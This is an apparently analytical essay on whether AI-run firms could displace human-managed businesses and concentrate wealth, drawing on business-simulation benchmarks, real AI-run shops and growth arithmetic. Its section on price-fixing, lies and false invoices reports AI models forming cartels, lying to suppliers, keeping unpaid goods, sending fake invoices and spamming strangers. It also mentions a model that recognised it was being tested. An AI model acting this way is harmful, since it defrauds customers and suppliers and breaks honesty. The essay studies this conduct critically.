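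These figures come from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It also estimates that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, as IT之家 reports. Claude led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously. Claude models graded Claude's role in about 15,000 tasks, so an error in how they judge that role would affect the estimates. If the 26% took no time and everything else took as long as before, the work would go only 1.35 times faster. People therefore still set much of the pace, even at a company with unusually good access to AI and unusually strong reasons to use it.

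AI might replace managers before many of the people they manage, since a manager's job, unlike a warehouse worker's, doesn't require a robot. *Looking back from 2041*, a fictional history posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes many companies with a human board and some human workers but effectively no human managers in between.

### Which bottlenecks a company can remove

The best evidence of how much AI is held back by work that still needs people comes from software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier. Using every generation of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, raised coding activity by 180%, but the number of projects rose by only 50%, and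 the number of releases, the finished versions that users can install, by 30%. The estimated elasticity of substitution between AI output and human effort was 0.25, which means that extra AI-written code is of little use without more people to check it and put it together.

New apps became more common in most of the four marketplaces studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. The study leaves out software that companies write for themselves, where the gains might be larger.

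These results will disappoint owners who hoped for 180% more software, but they also give those owners a reason to automate the later stages, where the gains are being lost. Demirer and colleagues expect the constraint to loosen if AI-written code comes to need less review or if AI takes over more of the steps that follow.

A company that replaces its own reviewers with AI still needs human patients for clinical trials. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that the pace at which AI transforms society will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's capabilities. Their example is medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery, but trials take years because of regulation and safety risks.

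Delays outside the company also weaken the case for removing its managers. Suppose trials take up 60% of the time needed to develop a drug, managers' decisions take 5%, and AI can do the remaining 35% instantly. The company then needs 65% of the original time with managers and 60% without them. Removing them makes it only about 8% faster, so an owner who trusts them more than the software could keep them and lose little speed. Premise 2 is strongest where almost nothing outside the company causes delay, as in online advertising or financial trading. Even AI development is limited by more than how fast staff work. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guesses in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that staff would have to work about five times as fast to double the overall pace of progress.

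Kapoor and colleagues do not think such bottlenecks are permanent, and they want institutions to find faster ways to test drugs. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers written by leading AI agents. Much of management is also open-ended, because it can take years to learn whether a new product line was a good idea. AI may therefore take over scheduling and purchasing well before it takes over strategy.

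### Shared mistakes and local knowledge

In a company staffed by copies of one AI system, the copies would share the same mistakes. If three human reviewers each miss a type of flaw 10% of the time, for unrelated reasons, all three will miss it only once in a thousand cases. Three copies of an AI system with the same blind spot will all miss it 10% of the time, and so will every other company that uses the system. Anthropic calculated that its automated reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past failures of its Claude website. But human engineers had written that code, so the test did not measure how well Claude catches errors that Claude itself tends to make. A company could use a rival developer's model as a second reviewer, but it would then have to settle disagreements between systems with different training, which would bring back some of the coordination costs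 that Dai expected to disappear.

An older objection comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that no central planner can run an economy well, because the necessary knowledge is scattered among the people on the spot and much of it can't be written down. Very large companies face the same difficulty. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, accept Hayek's reasoning but think AI could remove two of the conditions it depends on, by turning local knowledge into data and by letting head office process much more of it.

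They model a head office and N local managers who may each own their local assets, such as a café and its ovens. Coordination by head office makes investment λ times as productive. A manager working alone achieves a fraction α of what the manager and head office can achieve together. Head office can process information about only K of the N sites. If local knowledge can travel, central ownership is certain to produce more when

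λ > (N/K) × [1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)]

In a chain of 100 cafés with α at 0.2, coordination has to make investment twelve times as productive before this condition holds if head office can keep track of only ten cafés, but just over 1.2 times as productive if it can keep track of all 100. If the knowledge cannot be passed to head office, however, local ownership is better in the model, no matter how powerful head office's computers are.

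Some retailers centralised day-to-day shop decisions long before modern AI. In the 1980s the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used software at headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough, which biscuits to bake and when to hand out free samples. Its co-founder Debbi Fields said a shop manager's job was "to execute the plan – not to plan".

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms and less freedom for local managers, but they also describe cases that favour local decisions. Machines may handle rare situations badly because they have little data on them, and some decisions cannot wait for a signal to travel to a distant computer. These are good reasons to doubt that one company will run everything, but weaker reasons to expect people to stay in charge, because the local decision-maker could be another AI system.

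Very large firms would also lose market discipline. Patel, again following Branwen, argues that a company's internal plans need an outside check, which profits and losses provide, and that one that grows too large may lose touch with what customers want. Dai thought that separate accounts for each division would show which ones to close. Shah replied that the company may have to keep even a badly run division if it has a monopoly, because no competitor could replace it. Dai also recalled that many intellectuals had once expected central planning to outperform markets, and called this a cautionary tale about using theory to predict the future.

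### Laws, customers and rival countries

Some jobs will stay with people because the law requires it or customers insist on it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention licences for pilots, doctors and engineers, rules that require human oversight in finance and criminal justice, and people's wish for a human judge or therapist. Rules on who pays when an AI system causes harm are still largely unwritten, and they could make owners reluctant to operate without a person who is accountable for decisions.

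Laws that require people to approve AI's work may preserve their jobs without giving them real control. An engineer who has to approve 500 AI-made designs in an eight-hour day has less than a minute for each. If the law also limits how many designs one engineer may approve, the engineer can check each one more carefully, but the company will be slower.

The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi are sceptical of the idea of a frictionless organisation. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), they deny that AGI promises a "truly post-human bureaucracy". They expect the future to come from a collision between imperfect technology and imperfect, highly complex societies. Loyal AI staff would settle conflicts only within a company. Its suppliers, regulators and customers would still want different things, and bargaining with them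 would take time. But an AI-run firm would lose its advantage only if these outside dealings took up most of the work.

Shah thought antitrust laws would keep any company from becoming too powerful. Dai doubted the laws would last, because a country that put its whole economy under one AGI might outgrow countries that did not. Shah answered that inefficient countries, unlike inefficient companies, do not go out of business, so competition between countries is much weaker unless it becomes military. Dai replied that inefficient countries would survive but lose bargaining power.

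Shah's answer means that a country could choose to keep people in management and accept slower growth. Trade would make that choice harder to sustain. Unless the country restricted imports from companies without human managers, its own companies would have to compete with them at home.

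## How AI systems have performed when given businesses to run

Researchers have begun to put AI systems in charge of businesses, some simulated and some with real customers. The best systems now make money in simulations, but most of the real businesses lost money. None of these tests had AI and human managers run matching businesses side by side, so the results are only indirect evidence for or against premise 2.

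### Simulated companies

In *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), AI models run a fictional software company for 500 simulated days. The company starts with $1 million and no customers, and the model can set prices, buy advertising, fund research and negotiate with large clients. Customers subscribe if they consider the product good enough for its price. Their standards differ, and the model has to infer them from sales, cancellations and complaints on a simulated social network, while tastes change and rival products improve.

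Many runs ended in bankruptcy. Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 each finished the best of their three runs with more than $1 million, but none of them made a profit in every run. Every model did worse than a conventional program that followed fixed rules. Opus 4.8 at first attracted more customers than Fable 5, but it became passive once it had built up some cash, and its customer count fell to zero partway through. The score counts only final cash, so a company can do well with no customers left.

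Yan, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *CEO Arena*, made eight companies compete for the same customers, also over 500 days. Each starts with $500,000, and its AI chief executive can change prices, orders and budgets once a week. If v measures how attractive a customer finds an offer, the chance that the customer picks it is

P = e^v / (e^(v₀) + the sum of e^v over all offers)

where v₀ is the appeal of buying from none of the companies. Suppose each company makes one offer, and all eight offers and the option of not buying are equally attractive, with v = 0. Each company then gets a ninth of the customers, or 11%. If one company raises the v of its offer to 1, perhaps by cutting its price, its share rises to 25%, and seven-eighths of that gain comes from its rivals. This is how premise 2 supposes that AI-run firms would displace human-run ones.

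Yan and colleagues ran one line-up of eight AI models and eight more line-ups in which a fixed set of rules replaced one of the models. They ran each line-up three times with different random events, which made 27 markets and 216 company results. A company's score is its final cash plus the resale value of its stock, minus what it was worth at the start.

| Chief executive | Average score | Bankruptcies |
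|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | +$116,940 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +$98,440 | 0% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | +$8,040 | 0% |
| Fixed rules | −$47,300 | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −$114,500 | 4.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −$119,790 | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −$159,330 | 12.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −$314,360 | 12.5% |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | −$434,880 | 37.5% |

Three models beat the fixed rules, though Qwen's average gain was small and did not appear in every repeat. The rules were also a weak baseline, since they lost money and Yan and colleagues had selected them in markets of nine companies instead of eight. The same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, lost to the rules in CEO-Bench and beat them in CEO Arena, so the different results do not show that models improved between the tests.

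When GPT-5.6 Sol replaced the fixed rules running a company, that company ended about $132,000 better off, and its seven rivals ended about $221,000 worse off in total. Sol spent heavily on marketing and capacity. GPT-6 Astra repeatedly trimmed stock and capacity it didn't need, and its company gained about $116,000. Its rivals also ended about $350,000 better off in total, because on average they cut their spending by more than they lost in sales. A well-run AI firm therefore doesn't necessarily drive out its competitors, at least when those competitors are mostly AI systems that adjust their own spending.

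### Successive models on the same test

*Vending-Bench 2* gives the clearest comparison of successive models. Andon Labs, a company that studies how AI systems run businesses, starts each model with $500 and a simulated vending machine in San Francisco, and scores it on its bank balance after a simulated year. The model has to find suppliers, negotiate with them by email, set prices and deal with complaints. Some suppliers try to cheat it, others go out of business, and customers may demand refunds at any time. The table combines the benchmark's leaderboard with results from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

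| Developer | Average final balance of selected models |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 $7,524; GPT-5.6 Sol $9,619; GPT-6 Astra $15,515; GPT-6 Sol $14,428 |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.6 $8,018; Opus 4.7 $10,937; Opus 5 $11,182; Opus 5.5 $9,235 |
| xAI | Grok 4.3 $35; Grok 4.5 $3,887; Grok 4.6 $9,047; Grok 4.7 $10,537 |

The best score has risen by about $822 a month, but the gains are uneven. The scores of the last three Opus models in the table differ by less than the margin of error on Opus 5's score alone, about $2,100.

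Being good at other work does not guarantee a high score either. Claude Fable 5.2, which did well on the Remote Labor Index, ranked only 12th in November 2026, according to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). The model suspected all year that it was being tested, and it even recalled details from a paper about the benchmark. It thought a supplier's bankruptcy was staged. It also placed orders too small for wholesale prices and bargained weakly. A model that recognises a test may behave better or worse in a real business.

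Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year, four times GPT-6 Astra's score. Suppose a manager costs $60,000 a year and can look after ten machines, or $6,000 a machine. If the manager matched the estimate, the owner would make about $56,500 a machine after paying the salary. GPT-6 Astra would leave the owner about $14,200 after $810 in computing costs. GPT-6 Sol costs only $104 to run but would leave slightly less, about $13,800. Even if the AI were free, the owner would make far more with the human manager. If the best score kept rising by $822 a month, it would take almost five years to reach $63,000, though progress may not be steady.

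Chen and colleagues also question these scores because a language model plays the suppliers in Vending-Bench, and it can reward promises that a real supplier would not believe.

### Businesses with real customers

In mid-2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs started Project Vend, in which Claude ran a small shop in a San Francisco office (IntuitionLabs). By August, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), AI agents were managing seven vending machines at AI companies and related firms. The agents chose the stock, prices and suppliers, and Andon Labs' staff restocked the machines for a fee.

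A year after the start, Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026) that the machine at Anthropic had been doing so well after six months that "it started to become a bit boring", and that "I don't actually think humans can do much better." Petersson is not a neutral judge, and his company's own estimate for the simulated machine suggests that people could do much better. Both could be right if an office machine has regular customers and little competition, which would leave a good manager less to improve.

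A similar experiment failed in December 2025. Anthropic staff who look for weaknesses in AI systems and journalists from the Wall Street Journal put one AI agent in charge of a vending kiosk and made a second its chief executive. The first agent ruined the business by spending its $1,000 on things like a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*.

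Early success can also be misleading. Andon Labs leased a café in Stockholm and had an AI agent called Mona run it. Two weeks later, PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) gave a very favorable account. But Google's Gemini lost $6,000 running the café before a GPT model replaced it, according to ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation*. Curiosity about an AI-run café may bring in customers who do not come back.

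Winning new customers has proved even harder. In *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, Bottleneck Labs gave GPT-5.6 Sol a computer, $350 and a working iPhone app with 61 users, and told it to grow the business as much as possible. The model made several useful changes to the code but spent most of its 24 hours looking for a way to reach new users. The app ended with 66 users and no new revenue.

The follow-up, Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), gave each of seven models $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. None earned anything. Together they spent only about $360 of their $2,100 on transactions, while the computing cost about $2,800. Almost all chose to sleep for most of the 72 hours, one for over 40 hours without a break.

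The newest models did slightly better in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* (MMM-Bench), published on 5 December 2026. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece, and all 15 lost money. According to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), the agents could not contact strangers to sell to them, had to deliver within 24 hours and had to offer something customers could not get from a chatbot.

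All 15 businesses started with $1,000 and lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra had the smallest average loss, $89, although it sold nothing. It spent about $65 per business on advertising but interpreted the delivery rule so strictly that it turned paying customers away. It had concluded that doing nothing would be most profitable, which Andon Labs attributed more to pessimism than to data, according to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026).

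Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales, mostly of energy reports for builders and printed programmes for funerals, and lost $203 per business. Gemini 4 Neon made the other sale and lost $256 per business. The ranking could easily change if the test were repeated, because each model had only five businesses and the funeral business accounted for half of Claude's losses.

A rough estimate from Claude's sales suggests that a human-run business that bought the same advertisements might also have lost money. Claude's five businesses took in $698 and lost $1,013, so they spent about $1,711. According to Faisal, 1.7% of the people who clicked on Claude's advertisements bought something, against about 4% for a typical human-run business. At 4%, the same clicks would have brought in about $1,640, leaving a small loss even if the extra orders had cost nothing to fulfil.

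New businesses rarely make a profit in three days, and $1,000 is not much money for finding customers. The AI systems were also banned from contacting strangers, which many small firms rely on to find customers. These conditions may make the systems look less capable than they are. On the other hand, the losses leave out the cost of computing, and Andon Labs supplied the bank accounts, payment systems and web hosting that a new owner would normally have to arrange.

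### Price-fixing, lies and false invoices

Andon Labs also runs an arena version of Vending-Bench, in which several models run vending machines at the same location and each is scored only on its own balance. The models can email one another under pseudonyms, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). In one game, all the models bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that none of them sell for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch article that Reece (2026) summarises.

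Suppose three machines sell a total of 300 bottles a day, each bottle costs the sellers $1.50, and customers always buy the cheapest. If all three sellers charge $2.15 and share the customers equally, each makes a profit of $65 a day. If Sol charged $2.14 instead, it would sell all 300 bottles and make $192. But if the others then undercut Sol, the price could fall almost to $1.50 and leave nobody with much profit. Each seller therefore benefits if the others keep to an agreed price, but is tempted to undercut them for a larger share of sales.

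Claude models have often tried to fix prices. In early 2026, Opus 4.6 organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3, Futurism reports. In *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Andon Labs reports that Fable 5 was the only one of three models in a game to start price-fixing. Fable 5 also planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies, and it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations. Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its arena games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered price-fixing about thirty times and rejected it every time, so a model with a strong incentive to make money evidently does not have to join cartels.

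Opus 5.5 lied to suppliers. In one run, it was paying $1.35 per soda but told another supplier it was paying $1.00, a discount it had requested but not received. The new supplier matched the false price. GPT-6 Sol also lied to suppliers, and it kept goods it had never paid for. In its notes, Grok 4.7 wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose.

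GPT-6 Astra had the highest score without ever lying, earning about $6,300 more than Opus 5.5. But a lie that lowers the price a business pays for soda still raises its profits if nobody checks the claim.

Vending-Bench's instructions may encourage such behaviour, since they tell the model that it will be judged solely on its "bank account balance". A model that suspects it is in a simulation might also think its lies harm nobody. But Bottleneck Labs' agents treated real people just as badly. After email providers blocked its messages, Qwen 3.8 sent strangers invoices for more than $12,000 for work it had not done, which Bottleneck Labs cancelled. Grok 4.5 collected the addresses of about 780 job seekers and spammed them. Under the stricter rules of MMM-Bench, Gemini 4 Neon twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms, while Fable 5.2 refused to enter a false one.

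Misconduct can raise an AI-run firm's profits without making it better at serving customers, and price-fixing may protect its human-run rivals. For example, a human-run machine with total costs of $2.00 a bottle would survive while a cartel kept the price at $2.15, but would close if competition drove the price down to $1.60. Premise 2 depends on AI-run firms using their lower costs to undercut others. A cartel would slow that process at the customers' expense.

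### What would count as an AI-run firm winning

A convincing test would randomly assign similar businesses, such as the branches of a café chain, to AI or human managers and compare their profits after at least a year. The human managers should be allowed to use the same AI systems as assistants, because an AI-run firm would compete with people who use them. The accounts should include salaries, computing, fines and the time people spend correcting the AI's mistakes.

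The test would also have to be much larger than MMM-Bench. By a common rule of thumb, a study needs about

n = 16/d²

businesses in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Here d is the difference in average profit between the groups, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much profits vary from one business to another. If AI management raised profits by half a standard deviation, each group would need 64 branches. For a fifth of a standard deviation, it would need 400.

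Simulations can provide performance figures cheaply, but models may detect that they are in one, and real businesses are hard to run twice under the same conditions. According to ZenML, Andon Labs has tried to address both problems with "digital clones", which copy the state of a real business into a simulation. The results would still depend on the simulated customers behaving like real ones.

If the AI-run branches earned more in such a trial, owners in that industry would have a good reason to replace their managers with AI. To support premise 2 more broadly, independent AI-run firms would also have to take customers from human-run rivals for several years, without cartels, fraud or investors who cover their losses. But if newer models kept scoring higher in simulations while their real businesses kept losing to human-run ones of the same age and size, the simulations would be poor evidence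 that AI can outcompete human managers.

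## How shares of wealth change when owners reinvest at different rates

If AI-run firms did beat human-run ones, their owners would collect the profits, and what those owners did with the money would determine who held most of the wealth decades later. Under premise 3, wealth goes to the owners who reinvest the largest share of it at the highest return. That follows from simple arithmetic, but large fortunes have been breaking up for centuries, so the premise depends on whether the causes would stop once machines did nearly all the work.

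### How a small share grows

Suppose a holder of wealth earns a return r each year and reinvests a fraction s of it. The holder's wealth then grows at the rate

g = s × r

and the ratio between two holders, A and B, after t years is

A_t / B_t = (A_0 / B_0) × [(1 + g_A) / (1 + g_B)]^t

If both grow at the same rate, the bracket equals 1 and their shares never change. Someone with 1% of the world's wealth would still have 1% a thousand years later. Trammell and Patel think incomes would then stay at a Gini coefficient of perhaps 0.95, on a scale where 0 means everyone receives the same and 1 means one person receives everything. The highest recorded figure for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

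Any lasting difference in growth compounds. Suppose AI-held capital starts at 1% of all wealth and the AI systems reinvest everything it earns, while people reinvest half of what their 99% earns and spend the rest. If both earn 20% a year, AI-held capital grows by 20% and people's capital by 10%, so the ratio between them rises by about 9% a year. The ratio has to rise 99-fold for the two to be equal, which takes

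t = ln 99 / ln(1.2 / 1.1) ≈ 53 years

At a return of 100%, the ratio rises by a third each year and the two are equal after about 16 years.

| Years | AI-held share at a 20% return | AI-held share at a 100% return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 2.4% | 15% |
| 16 | 3.9% | 50% |
| 25 | 8.2% | 93% |
| 53 | 50% | over 99.9% |

In the slower case, the share is still under 4% after 16 years, which would be easy to overlook. People also grow richer throughout, and by the time they hold only half of all wealth, they have 156 times as much as at the start.

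The starting share matters much less than the return and the gap in reinvestment. If AI-held capital began with a 0.1% share, the process would take 79 years instead of 53. It takes about 190 years if the return is 5%, and 273 years if the return is 20% but people reinvest nine-tenths of their income.

The example assumes that people have no wages, nobody pays taxes and the return never falls. The result also depends heavily on the assumption that people's spending rises in step with their wealth. If they instead spent the same amount every year as in the first year and reinvested the rest, AI-held capital would level off at about 2% of all wealth, because people's spending would soon be tiny compared with their income. On Patel's podcast, Imas pointed out that people have become far richer since 1820 and that their consumption has risen too, which supports the original assumption.

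The example also assumes that all people save at the same rate. Suppose instead that the people who own a tenth of all wealth reinvested everything, as the AI systems do. The AI systems' share of wealth would then never exceed about 9%, while these patient owners' share would approach 91% and everyone else's would shrink towards zero. Premise 3 alone therefore leads to a few savers owning nearly everything, and those savers could be people. To overtake the most patient people, AI systems would need a further advantage, such as value leakage, which means that they keep part of the new wealth financed by human-owned capital.

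### What has broken up fortunes so far

Wages have been the main obstacle to wealth concentrating among the owners who reinvest most, because they let people without capital start saving. Suppose capital earns 5% a year and receives 30% of all income. For every $100 of capital, owners then receive $5 a year and workers about $12. If people save only half of the $5, their wealth grows by 2.5% a year. If they also save a tenth of their wages, it grows by 3.7%. Saving a little over a fifth of their wages would let them match the 5% growth of an AI system that reinvested everything. Full automation eliminates wages almost by definition, so people without capital could no longer start saving this way.

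If machines no longer needed workers, poor countries would also stop catching up with rich ones. For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest, because they had plenty of workers who became much more productive with imported machines. Without that advantage, Trammell and Patel argue, each country's income per person will stay roughly in proportion to the capital it started with. Oil or minerals could help some countries, but natural resources account for only about 5% of the world's income, and foreigners own many of those in poor countries.

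Heirs who spend have been another obstacle to the concentration of wealth. A grandchild who wastes the family fortune today can still get a job, and so can the grandchild's children. Trammell and Patel write that without wages, a family could essentially never recover from such a splurge. Heirs would still break up individual fortunes, but the money would go to more careful owners and stay there. Many old families lost ground without spending much because they held the wrong assets. Patel noted that a small fraction of the economy of a hundred years ago accounts for most of the value created since, and that it was very hard to invest in the whole economy before index funds. The Rockefellers' heirs might be trillionaires if they had been able to do so.

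War changes shares of wealth only if some owners lose a larger fraction of their wealth than others. A war that destroyed half of everyone's machines would leave shares unchanged. Automation would not end war, though Trammell and Patel think AI might be used to make the world more stable. But automation could make the effects of war last longer. After past wars, families rebuilt their savings out of wages, but an owner who lost everything in a fully automated economy would have no wages to rebuild from.

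It is harder to dismiss the role of new entrepreneurs in spreading wealth. Much of each year's growth comes from small firms that expand quickly by taking customers from older ones, which makes their founders and early employees rich. Trammell and Patel expect this to stop spreading wealth once the entrepreneurs are AI systems that somebody owns, because a successful new company would then enrich whoever owned the system that thought of it.

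For now, wealth is becoming more concentrated at the top even as the households there change. *The new K-shaped economy splits the rich from the ultra-rich* (Osmonbekov, 2026) cites Federal Reserve data showing that the richest 0.1% of American households held nearly $28 trillion in mid-2026, up from $13.4 trillion at the end of 2019. The group's wealth grew about 12% a year, against 8% for the rest of the top 1%. This is probably because the very richest hold more of their wealth in company shares and less in housing, which would make the gap more a result of unequal returns than of unequal saving. But the data cover whichever households are in the top 0.1% at the time, and some are there because they own companies that hardly existed ten years ago. The economist Eric Zwick told Osmonbekov that the split seems to come from recent shocks rather than a deep change in the economy.

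Falling returns have also limited the growth of fortunes, and they slow any change in shares. In the example, the gap between the two growth rates is half the return, so it narrows as the return drops. If the return started at 20% and halved every 25 years, AI-held capital would level off at about 23% of all wealth, or about 90% if the return halved every 50 years. Full automation removes the usual reason for falling returns, a shortage of workers to use the machines, but shortages of land or energy could still lower returns.

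### Who would end up owning most

If these obstacles disappear, Trammell and Patel expect nearly all wealth to go to those who start out richest, save the most, invest roughly according to a formula called the Kelly rule, and can commit themselves and their heirs to keep saving and investing this way.

Wealth is already distributed very unequally, especially company shares, which Trammell and Patel expect to gain more from automation than houses will. These are their figures for publicly traded shares owned by American households in 2023.

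| Households, by wealth | Part of all shares |
|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 54% |
| Next 9% | 39% |
| Next 40% | 6% |
| Poorest 50% | 1% |

The richest 1% still owned more than half of stocks in October 2026, according to International Business Times' *Wall Street Is Trading Near Record Highs* (2026). Total household wealth is less concentrated, but *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth* (Beren, 2026) reports that the top 1% hold a larger share of it than at any time since records began in 1989. The poorest half hold 2.3%, about half of it in property. Cheap houses don't help make chips or robots, and very rich people are unlikely to bid up their prices.

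Starting rich also helps because large investors often earn higher returns. Piketty found that the largest American university endowments did better than smaller ones from 1980 to 2010, which he attributed to their having better managers and a wider choice of investments. If large investors earned 12% a year and small ones 10%, and both reinvested everything, the ratio of the large fortunes to the small ones would double about every 38 years.

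Private companies could widen this gap, since most people cannot buy shares in them. Their share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Trammell and Patel link the rise to firms whose value lies in secret technology. A large investor can pay experts to examine such a firm before buying, while a small investor has to guess and so will offer less. If a few people came to own nearly all wealth, firms would also have little reason to seek money from anyone else.

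By June 2026, Trammell sounded less worried about this. On Patel's podcast he said that private companies made up well under 20% of the market value of American companies, excluding tiny ones, and that OpenAI and Anthropic would probably list their shares before long. AI might also make it cheaper for firms to produce the disclosures that stock markets require. His best guess was that it would keep getting easier for ordinary people to own a share of the whole economy.

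Skill at picking investments would matter less than it does today, because anyone with the same budget could eventually buy the same AI advice. Investors would still differ in how much risk they took, which is where the Kelly rule comes in. Suppose a bet has a 60% chance of doubling the stake and a 40% chance of losing it. Someone who stakes a fraction f of their wealth every round can expect it to grow, in the long run, at a rate per round of

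0.6 × ln(1 + f) + 0.4 × ln(1 − f)

The Kelly rule is to choose the f that maximizes this. Here that f is 20%, and wealth grows by about 2% a round. A cautious investor who stakes 5% sees their wealth grow by only 0.9% a round. A bold investor who stakes 50% gains 10% a round on average, but a few very lucky winners account for that average. The typical bold investor loses about 3% a round and eventually has almost nothing left.

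Trammell and Patel point out that if everyone saves at the same rate and can make the same investments, those who stay close to the Kelly rule will almost certainly end up owning nearly everything. They note that people who are not already rich can hope to catch up only by taking even more risk, and that most who try will go bust.

The last requirement is that the plan continue after its author dies. Family trusts can already stop heirs from spending quickly. American foundations generally have to spend 5% of their assets each year, so a foundation that earns 7% grows by only 2%. If it earned 20%, it would grow by 15% a year, faster than the people in the example who reinvest half.

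### Whether AI systems would save more than people

An AI system doesn't need food or a pension, but how much it saved would depend on its aims. One that aimed to cover a city in sculptures as soon as possible would spend its money quickly. Patel argues that if AI systems, or the firms they run, differ in how much they reinvest, selection will eventually leave most of the wealth with the ones that reinvest most, even if they were rare to begin with.

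Trammell agreed, arguing that people who always have a use for more capital, perhaps because they want to explore space or create as many happy beings as possible, have more reason to save than people who are easily satisfied, so in the long run they end up with most of the wealth. Patel suggested that some of the richest people already behave like this. For example, Mark Zuckerberg could have Meta pay out its profits and spend his share, but he prefers to let the company build more data centres.

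Imas doubted that many people value accumulation for itself, arguing that once they have enough comforts, they mostly want admiration. Great industrialists of the past, for example, ended up building libraries. Imas added that if owners had all the capital they could use, returns would fall and owners would have less reason to invest. But when Patel replied that a few exceptions would be enough, Imas had no answer. According to Trammell, such exceptions have not already taken over because they died and their children or foundations spent the money.

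AI systems could avoid that fate, since they need not die or change their aims, as Christiano argued. This seems a better reason to expect their wealth to outgrow people's than any natural tendency to save. But selection takes time. If systems that reinvested everything held only a hundredth of the AI-held capital in the example, or 0.01% of all wealth, and all other holders reinvested half, those systems would need 106 years to reach half of all wealth at a return of 20%. Human owners could also copy the strategy by telling aligned AI systems to reinvest everything on their behalf, though they would have to stick to that decision for just as long.

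### Land, energy and property rights

By the time AI-held capital reaches half of all wealth in the example, total wealth has grown 312-fold at a return of 20% and about 1,300-fold at 100%. Albrecht notes that returns on capital could fall if land or energy ran short, because machines need space and power. Trammell and Patel accept that natural resources might eventually earn nearly all income if people filled the world with solar panels and robot factories, but they expect this to take a long time. Land outside cities is still cheap, and the price of a typical American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

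A shortage of land would slow the growth of machine wealth, but it would not spread wealth evenly, because the income from land would go to its owners. At first, most landowners would be people. That could change if they sold, and an owner who spends half of each year's income is more likely to sell than one who spends nothing.

Another objection is that property rights may not last long enough for any of this to matter. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi agrees that Trammell and Patel's conclusions follow from their assumptions but finds the assumptions implausible, including the belief that the law would keep protecting fortunes of any size. He quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compared this belief to writing "I OWN YOU" on a card and waving it at the sea. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* raises the possibility that AI will change the world so much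 that ordinary property relations become meaningless.

Guive Assadi favours giving AI systems property rights. In an interview, *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (Filan, 2026), he gave a reason for these systems to respect human ownership, which is that seizing human property might damage the capital markets they relied on too. Zvi expects that AI systems could agree to take human property while respecting one another's, much as states have often robbed rich minorities that had no power to resist.

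This objection is weakest when returns are very high, because the process then takes 16 years, and property law could plausibly last that long. It is much stronger at a return of 5%, where the process takes about 190 years, longer than most of today's states have existed. But if property rights collapsed, people would not necessarily be better off, because whoever controlled the machines, or could take them by force, would decide how to use them.

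## Who owns and who controls capital managed by AI

Someone who owns a barber shop has legal title to it, receives its profits and decides how to run it. These rights can also be split among different people. In a pension fund, trustees may hold the title while pensioners receive the profits and a hired manager picks the investments. Premise 4 is that AI systems come to control part of the world's capital, in law or in practice. AI systems have no legal title to anything today, but they can already decide how capital is used.

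### A fund, a company and a wallet

Suppose an AI system manages a $100 million fund for human clients. The clients are entitled to the profits and can withdraw their money, but the system decides every trade. If the system puts $2 million into a data centre to run more copies of itself, that $2 million becomes AI-held. The clients may not notice if the data centre earns a decent return, and moving their money helps little if every rival fund rents the same AI model.

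A delivery company in which an AI system makes all the decisions is much like the fund as long as it has human shareholders, who can vote to replace the system. If it has no shareholders or other members, the company itself owns the vans and keeps the profits, and no person is entitled to a dividend or a vote. Courts could still make it pay its debts.

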